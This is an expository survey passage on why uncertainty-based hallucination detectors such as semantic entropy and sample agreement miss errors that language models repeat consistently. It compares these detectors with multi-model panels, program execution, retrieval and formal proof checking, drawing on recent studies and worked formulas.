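*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of Canada?" and the answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The two Toronto answers form one group, so the three groups have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.04 with natural logarithms. The maximum for four samples is 1.39, when all four differ. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would correctly flag these answers, since the capital is Ottawa.

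If the model had answered "Toronto" all four times, the entropy would be zero, just as it would be for four correct answers of "Ottawa". Drawing more samples doesn't help, because fifteen identical answers also have zero entropy, whether they are right or wrong, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC. For semantic entropy, pick a random wrong answer with entropy $H_w$ and a random right answer with entropy $H_r$. Then

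$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(H_w > H_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(H_w = H_r).$$

Errors that never vary have zero entropy, so they can tie with a right answer but never score higher. If a share $q$ of the right answers also have zero entropy, the formula gives an AUROC of $q/2$ on these errors, which is at most 0.5, the level of chance.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on such errors. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed. The count therefore depends on the settings, and a higher temperature would turn some self-consistent errors into inconsistent ones.

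The study counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors in total, but a larger share of their errors repeated every time.

Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of this pattern, although they could produce it. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If wrong answer keys were the main cause, two capable models should have made the same errors more often.

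Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |
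| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Every detector did worse on self-consistent errors, but semantic entropy's scores dropped the most. Across four models and two datasets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. (The few values above 0.5 presumably arose because the detector's samples or groups didn't exactly match those used to classify the errors.) *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities and still reports that consistently confident hallucinations are difficult to identify.

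A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors. If a share $s$ of the errors are self-consistent and the right answers stay the same, the AUROC is the weighted average

$$\text{AUROC} = s \times 0.46 + (1-s) \times 0.88$$

for semantic entropy in the table. It is 0.80 when a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.54 when four fifths are. A model that corrects its scattered mistakes but keeps its repeated ones will thus make the detector look worse, even though the user sees fewer errors.

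The last row of the table describes Tan and colleagues' own proposal. They gave the question and Llama's answer to a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, and trained a probe on that model's internal state. The final score was a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model helped because it rarely shared Llama's repeated errors.

The second model's size also mattered. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter version instead raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain came from having a more capable model read the answer. The method also needs labelled examples for training and access to the second model's internal state, which most commercial developers don't provide.

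None of these were reasoning models, and they answered short questions directly. Reasoning could make self-consistent errors rarer or more common. Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often with thinking on, which suggests that reasoning makes them more common.

### High agreement on hard questions

Users often trust an answer if, say, 80% of the samples give it, rather than requiring all of them to agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this rule with 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model without reasoning training. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each GPQA or AIME question they were given.

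On GPQA, the largest model reached 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. That answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely improved the odds of it being right. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those. In a separate comparison, asking the mini model to reason step by step cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, though Ding found only borderline evidence that agreement then predicted correctness better.

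Part of the agreement between samples came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions in two ways and drew new samples. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with 25% for an even spread. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this false agreement.

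The most common answer can also depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They looked at GPQA questions on which at least 98% of GPT-4.1 mini's samples in one run agreed. In a second run, which someone else had collected with their own prompt, the most common answer was different 17% of the time. Fifty samples from one prompt can therefore make an answer look more settled than it is.

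They mainly wanted to separate a real preference for a wrong answer from chance agreement, which is common when there are only three wrong options. They predicted the agreement from the wrong answers in a question's other runs, and also simulated votes in which the errors were spread evenly over the wrong options.

In the published results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, converted here to percentages, about 87% of the samples gave the most common answer when that answer was wrong. Evenly spread errors would have produced about 38% agreement, and the model's preferences on each question would have produced about 79%. Chance therefore explains less than half of the agreement, and a stable preference for a particular wrong answer explains nearly all the rest. The method can't show whether that preference comes from a misconception in the training data, a favoured option position or a mistake in the answer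 key.

Such preferences also affect majority votes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drew 64 samples for each of 198 GPQA questions from two small models not trained for reasoning. Majority voting was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions.

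This happens because a large vote nearly always returns the model's most common answer. Voting therefore harms performance on nearly every question where that answer is wrong, which for Qwen was about 63% of questions.

The study also tested a rule meant to limit voting to questions where it helps. The rule drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as with 64 samples every time, and the rule used about a third fewer samples. In the group of questions with the most agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Llama did slightly better, at 30% to 33%, where its samples agreed less.

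The probability the model assigned to its final letter didn't help to choose between samples either. Even in Qwen samples that contradicted the majority, the final letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than any other. This fits Welch and colleagues' explanation that answer probability measures how well the answer fits the chain before it. The disagreement is between chains, so a detector has to sample whole chains to find it.

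### Tests on reasoning models

Sampling whole chains of thought from reasoning models takes a lot of compute. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports an abandoned attempt to repeat its experiment on three of these models. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, never finished an answer within 4,096 tokens. Two other groups completed larger tests in 2026.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They scored each answer by the agreement between samples, by the model's stated confidence, and by the average of the two. The table shows each score's AUROC on six of the tasks, averaged over the models.

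| Task | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Both signals, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Engineering | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| GPQA | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| History | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Agreement between samples helped detect errors on every task, but much more on some than on others. It worked best on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and unrelated mistakes rarely match, though this result is uncertain because it rests on only 60 questions. It worked worst on law and history. A large answer space isn't enough by itself. GSM8K also asks for numbers, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's agreement over eight samples had an AUROC of only 0.60 there.

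Combining the two signals usually worked better than drawing more samples. Two samples with stated confidence matched or beat eight samples without it on every task in the table except law. Del and colleagues found that the signals were least alike with few samples, which is also when combining them helped most.

They also compared long and short thinking in gpt-oss-20b and found that agreement was a much weaker signal with long thinking. However, they gave both modes the same total number of tokens, so short thinking got more samples. Althoubi used eight samples in both modes and found a smaller drop.

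Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested semantic entropy on seven reasoning models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its AUROC averaged 0.74 with ten samples per question, but varied widely even within one model. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.87 on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 on GPQA.

The best signal also depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence performed better than semantic entropy on all three benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.75. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, semantic entropy performed better on all three, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77 against 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence.

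Pandey and colleagues propose a cheaper detector that needs only one response. It counts hedging words $h$, such as "perhaps", and checking words $v$, such as "verify", and calculates

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{h}{v+1}.$$

Combined with stated confidence, the ratio reached an average AUROC of 0.79 with about a tenth of the computation that semantic entropy needs. A quarter of the responses contained no hedging words, and 96.1% of those were right. Althoubi found that hedging counts mainly measured length, which may also explain part of this result, since a short response has fewer places to hedge. Training could also remove hedging words from a model's responses without making them more accurate.

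Pandey and colleagues read all 54 unhedged responses that the benchmark marked wrong and judged only 8 to be real errors. In 30 cases the answer key or the automatic grading was wrong, and in the other 16 the question was ambiguous. They didn't re-examine answers marked right, so their check could only raise the measured accuracy. But it suggests that benchmarks overstate how many confident errors strong models make, and they probably overstate the number of repeated errors too.

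Comparing complete answers may also miss information within the chains. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes a test in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning models' chains partway and had the models rewrite the rest. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC for telling right from wrong chains on the same question ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Even the low end of this range separates right from wrong better than Qwen2.5-7B's certainty about the final letter did.

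These studies used multiple-choice questions or maths problems, so they don't show how well semantic entropy works when a reasoning model answers a factual question from memory, such as the architect's age. A chain of reasoning built on one false fact would be most concerning for questions of this kind.

### Errors that survive a change of wording

A stricter test changes the question between samples. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on exam questions and calculations from finance. They made three variants of each question for each of ten types of change, including rewording it, shuffling the options, translating it and adding irrelevant text. They scored how consistent the answers were from 0 to 1.

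Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The share of consistent errors ranged from 48% on the easier exam questions to 83% on calculations with free-form answers. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 removed few of these errors, partly because four answers per question (the original and three variants) allow few scores between a split and full agreement.

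Highly consistent answers were still more likely to be correct. The published counts imply that 5.8% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Disagreement between samples was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but a user who checked only the less consistent answers would have missed most of the errors.

*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that process mortgage applications, reports a similar pattern. Each question appeared twice, with a different set of documents each time. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to be wrong on the second version if it had been wrong on the first, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The paper concludes that most errors come from stable false beliefs.

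The ratio doesn't prove that a model has stable false beliefs, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and guesses on the other half, with a 50% chance of being right. It is then three times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong after an error on the first as after a correct answer, even though it has no false beliefs. The measured ratios for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are well above three, but differences in difficulty must account for part of them. To identify a stable belief, one would also have to check that the two wrong answers match.

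### Why a fixed threshold is unsafe

The same threshold of 0.8 left 5.8% errors in the finance study and 48% in Ding's GPQA data. To see why, let $e$ be the share of all answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong answers with high agreement, and $r$ the share of right answers with high agreement. Then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{high agreement}) = \frac{es}{es + (1-e)r}.$$

The published figures give these values:

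| | Wrong overall ($e$) | Wrong answers with high agreement ($s$) | Right answers with high agreement ($r$) | Wrong among high-agreement answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 60% | 93% | 6% |
| GPQA, GPT-4.1 | 52% | 71% | 83% | 48% |

The comparison is rough because the studies measured agreement differently, but most of the gap comes from the error rates in the first column. If the finance models had been wrong 52% of the time and $s$ and $r$ had stayed the same, 41% of their high-agreement answers would have been wrong. An agreement threshold that works on questions a model usually gets right can therefore fail on harder ones, even if the model repeats its errors just as often.

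*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows how task difficulty affects the link between consistency and accuracy in AI agents. On easy tasks, GPT-5 was right 6.8 percentage points more often when it took nearly the same sequence of actions each time, and Gemini was right 16.5 points more often. On hard tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong, and about 70% of those were real errors. But the paper defined hard tasks as those where the models averaged below 40%, so most answers to them were bound to be wrong.

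The formula also shows that reasoning can make a detector that flags low agreement catch a smaller share of errors, even as the answers that pass it become more likely to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning lowers the error rate from 20% to 8%, but raises the share of errors with high agreement from 40% to 70% and the share of right answers with high agreement from 80% to 95%. The detector then catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%. But only 6% of the answers that pass are wrong, down from 11%, and the number of missed errors per hundred answers falls from 8 to 5.6.

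This benefit depends on the fall in the error rate. If thinking barely improves accuracy, as often happens when the model lacks the fact, a rise in repeated errors would make answers that most samples agree on less reliable. Agreement is therefore safest to use on maths problems that have many possible answers and that the model usually solves. It is weakest on hard multiple-choice questions and on subjects like law and history.

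Agreement between samples can also be used to decide when to stop sampling, even if the agreed answer might be wrong. Ding simulated a rule that stops once a consensus forms. It used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50 and made no more errors. If the model would give the same answer all 50 times, right or wrong, stopping after ten produces the same result with less computation.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small labelled sample from the intended task before trusting high-agreement answers, to measure how many errors remain above the threshold. The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate, because even if 6 of 100 high-agreement answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%. The estimate applies only to the model, thinking budget and kind of question tested, so a user who changes any of them has to measure again.

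## Detecting errors with other models and outside checks

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a second model may still answer differently. Tan and colleagues found that two older models shared few of their repeated errors, but more recent evidence is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues' finance study compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items, each a question with one type of change. If the two models had erred independently, they would have shared about 45 errors. They shared 282, and on 159 of those both models were consistently wrong.

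The paper concludes that combining models doesn't detect such errors, but this is true only where both models give the same wrong answer. Two different wrong answers would still reveal a problem.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Suppose two models both get the architect's age wrong. Comparing their answers exposes the error if one answers 38 and the other 52, but not if both answer 38. Researchers therefore need separate measurements of how often two models fail on the same questions and how often their wrong answers match.

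*Error correlation* usually measures the first. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and correlate the two models' scores. If each model is wrong on a share $e$ of the questions and both are wrong on a share $b$, then

$$\rho = \frac{b - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

If two models each get 20% of the questions wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on 4% of the questions and the correlation between their errors is 0. If they always fail on the same questions, both fail on 20% and the correlation is 1.

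*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm, which covered 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

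The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different developers. Accuracy mattered more than a shared developer on HELM, but less than a shared developer or basic design on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Kim and colleagues calculated their chance rates by assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of exam questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce part of the pattern. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger part of an accurate model's apparent errors. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier.

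Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that pairs of models that wrote most alike shared more wrong answers than pairs that wrote least alike, even after correcting for wrong options that many models choose. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match by chance. They then measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one was wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this overlap averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar.

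Tieman and Markou judged how similarly two models wrote by compressing the models' replies to unrelated open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. This method could help someone choose a second model without labelled questions, but they didn't test whether models chosen this way catch more errors.

With only two possible answers, failing together always means giving the same wrong answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied this case with judges that pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

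$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Ten weaker open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. The three strong judges' vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five of the weaker judges produced a panel of 11 that counted as 3.8 independent judges, but its vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

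Wrong reference labels may explain some of the high correlation among the strong judges. If 3% of the labels were wrong and judges with a measured error rate of 8% otherwise erred independently, their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.36.

### A formula for unanimous errors

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) combines both kinds of overlap in one model. Each member of a panel answers the question once, and the panel gives the most common answer. The members don't see each other's work, so an explanation for a wrong answer can't mislead them as it misled Cai and colleagues' judges.

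The model uses three quantities, which someone has to measure on questions with known answers:

- the members' average accuracy, $a$
- the average correlation between their errors, $\rho$
- the rate of shared misconceptions, $s$, which is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts other erring models too

All other wrong answers count as different from each other. Questions vary in difficulty, and they vary more when $\rho$ is higher. With $k = 1/\rho - 1$, the probability that all $M$ members give the same wrong answer is

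$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}.$$

The product is the probability that every member fails, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all choose the shared wrong answer.

If three models are each wrong on 20% of the questions and fail independently, all three are wrong on $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of the questions. With $s = 0.6$, they all choose the shared wrong answer in $0.6^3 = 21.6\%$ of those cases, or 0.17% of all questions. They are all right on $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of the questions, so about 0.3% of their unanimous answers are wrong. The table compares this rate with the rates at higher correlations.

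| Error correlation | All three fail | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous and right | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8% | 0.17% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.47 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 66.4% | 2.6% |
| 1 (same questions) | 20% | 4.3% | 80% | 5.1% |

The middle row uses the average correlation that Liu measured between models from different developers. Even when all three models fail on the same questions, a unanimous answer is much more likely to be correct than a single model's, because the models' wrong answers usually differ. If $s$ were also 1, 20% of the unanimous answers would be wrong, the same share as with a single model.

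Liu tested the formula on seven benchmarks with a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. It predicted the accuracy of the panel's vote to within 2.8 percentage points on average, but only if it allowed for several tempting wrong answers to each question. If it allowed for only one, it predicted unanimous errors on 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions, when the true figure was 14%.

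The panel was unanimously wrong on 3.0% of the science benchmark GPQA, 0.4% of MATH-500 and none of the 60 AIME problems. On OlympiadBench, another set of hard maths problems, the rate was 4.0%. This is higher than on GPQA, which counts against Liu's conclusion that models share misconceptions in science but hardly any in competition mathematics.

Unanimous errors can also be rare across all questions but common among the unanimous answers, which are the ones a user would trust. On GPQA, the four models rarely agreed, and 23% of their unanimous answers were wrong. On MATH-500, they agreed on 85% of the problems, and only 0.5% of those answers were wrong.

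Liu examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were correct answers in an unexpected format. In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key had the same energy per gram. Others look like real shared mistakes. In one, all four models set up a particle-accelerator problem the same way and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

### When a panel helps

Liu also compared the panel with *trained verifiers*, models that developers train to score solutions. Each method chose among the same 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. The table shows how often each method chose correctly. The second row gives the result of the best of four verifiers on each benchmark.

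| Selection method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 12 answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best trained verifier | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Panel of different models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |

On every benchmark, the panel did at least as well as the best of the four verifiers, though its lead over that verifier could be due to chance. It beat the other three by a statistically significant margin on both MATH-500 and GPQA. Most of the verifiers specialise in mathematics, so GPQA was outside their specialty.

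The panel may also have done well because its other members are strong models that solved each problem themselves. To separate ability from diversity, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. Using different models raised the vote's accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but changed it by between −0.8 and +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

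Even if voting across different models gives more accurate answers, their agreement isn't necessarily better at detecting errors. On AIME 2024, agreement between different models separated right from wrong votes less well than one model's agreement with itself, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), however, reports that for many combinations of models, pooling their samples improved both the majority vote and semantic entropy compared with sampling one model.

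Another method takes less compute because it doesn't generate new answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the words. The paper doesn't claim that this always works better than comparing samples.

Voting looks less useful when one model is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without access to outside sources. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

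Voting would help a user who didn't know which model to trust, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which scored 74.6% on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together, but that depends on what voting is compared with.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 87% also needs caution because some of the shared errors come from the test itself. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have or a court ruling issued after their training.

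In a radiology study, a vote among models beat the best single model when the models answered unaided, but not when they all received the same evidence. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions. The models answered each question first unaided and then with a report that was the same for every model. An "agentic" system, which searches in several steps and decides what to look up next, compiled the reports from a curated radiology reference.

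| 34 models, 169 questions | Unaided | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models behind the leading answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions the vote got right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions the best single model got right | 148 | 154 |

The report helped the weaker models most. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 88% to 84%, a drop that could be due to chance. The vote lost four questions, which could also be due to chance but is what we would expect if a misleading report led many models toward the same wrong answer. On 11 questions, agreement rose and the leading answer was wrong.

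Disagreement between the models remained a useful warning sign of error. With the report, the median share of models that gave the most common answer was 97% when that answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. At least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer for only three questions with the report and one question without it.

### Running a program

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that a detector with no outside knowledge or other way to verify answers can measure only how confident or consistent a model is, not whether it is right. Consistent with this, the scores of several common detectors in its tests distinguished stable from unstable answers better than right from wrong ones.

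In mathematics, a model can check an answer by writing a program and running it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition problems. Three open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, answered each problem 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, none of the 16 responses contained the right answer, so only new attempts could correct the vote.

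Ma and Zhang then collected eight new attempts at each problem and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. The attempts were either more reasoning by the same model, programs that it wrote and the researchers ran, or reasoning by one of the other two models. If a method corrects $R$ errors and introduces $D$ new ones in $N$ cases, accuracy changes by $(R-D)/N$. Two methods with the same accuracy gain can therefore introduce very different numbers of new errors.

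More reasoning by the same model overturned the vote in only 1% of cases when five of the eight attempts had to agree, and never when seven had to. With five agreeing programs, the method corrected 2.8 errors per hundred cases and introduced 0.7, while with six it corrected 2.6 and introduced none.

The extra reasoning failed mainly because the new responses didn't agree on an answer. When the vote was wrong, no answer appeared in five or more of the eight new responses in 65% of cases. In another 31%, at least five gave the same wrong answer as the vote. More samples may therefore reveal that something is wrong even when they don't provide the right answer.

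Ma and Zhang's published shares imply that about 22% of all the votes were wrong. That figure falls to about 8% among votes that at least six of eight new reasoning responses confirmed, and to about 3% among votes that at least six of eight programs confirmed. But the programs confirmed only 48% of the votes, compared with 69% for the new responses, partly because many programs produced no usable answer.

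A smaller test suggests that running the programs matters, not just writing them. When gpt-oss-20b only predicted what its programs would output, the predictions never overturned a vote. Running the same programs overturned 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but those votes came from only five problems.

A program that runs without an error can still solve the wrong problem. Running it checks the calculation, but not whether the model translated the question into code correctly. For example, a program that calculates the architect's age from the wrong starting year, 1874, will print 38 every time.

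The third method, asking another model, corrected the most errors when that model was the more accurate of the two. It then corrected 9 errors per hundred cases with five agreeing responses. But no combination clearly beat the more accurate model on its own. With help from Qwen3-30B, the weakest model's accuracy rose 14 points from 69.6%, to just below the 84.2% that Qwen3-30B reached alone. If a better model is available, it usually makes more sense to use it from the start than to have it correct a weaker one.

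### Looking up sources and checking proofs

For a factual question, the obvious outside check is *retrieval*, or searching documents for evidence. A search might find a biography that gives the architect's birth year as 1847. Zhao and colleagues also found that when GPT-5 mini has access to search, longer thinking can reduce false answers instead of adding to them.

Finding a source doesn't establish that the source is correct, up to date or relevant. If the biography has the wrong birth year, retrieval will confirm the error. Manrique and colleagues cite research in which commercial legal tools gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents. In their own tests of models without a search tool, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. Some of the others didn't exist, which a database search would catch. The rest were real but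 didn't fit the question, so a checker would have to read them to notice.

Formal proof checking gives a much stronger guarantee, but for a narrower class of claims. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules, so persuasive wording has no effect on the result. It would reject the circular arguments and hidden assumptions that Guo and colleagues found in models' written proofs, because it requires every assumption to be explicit.

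The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the original question, since a model can correctly prove an easier or slightly different theorem. A proof assistant also can't test facts about the world. It can verify that 1912 − 1874 = 38, but it can't determine when the architect was born.
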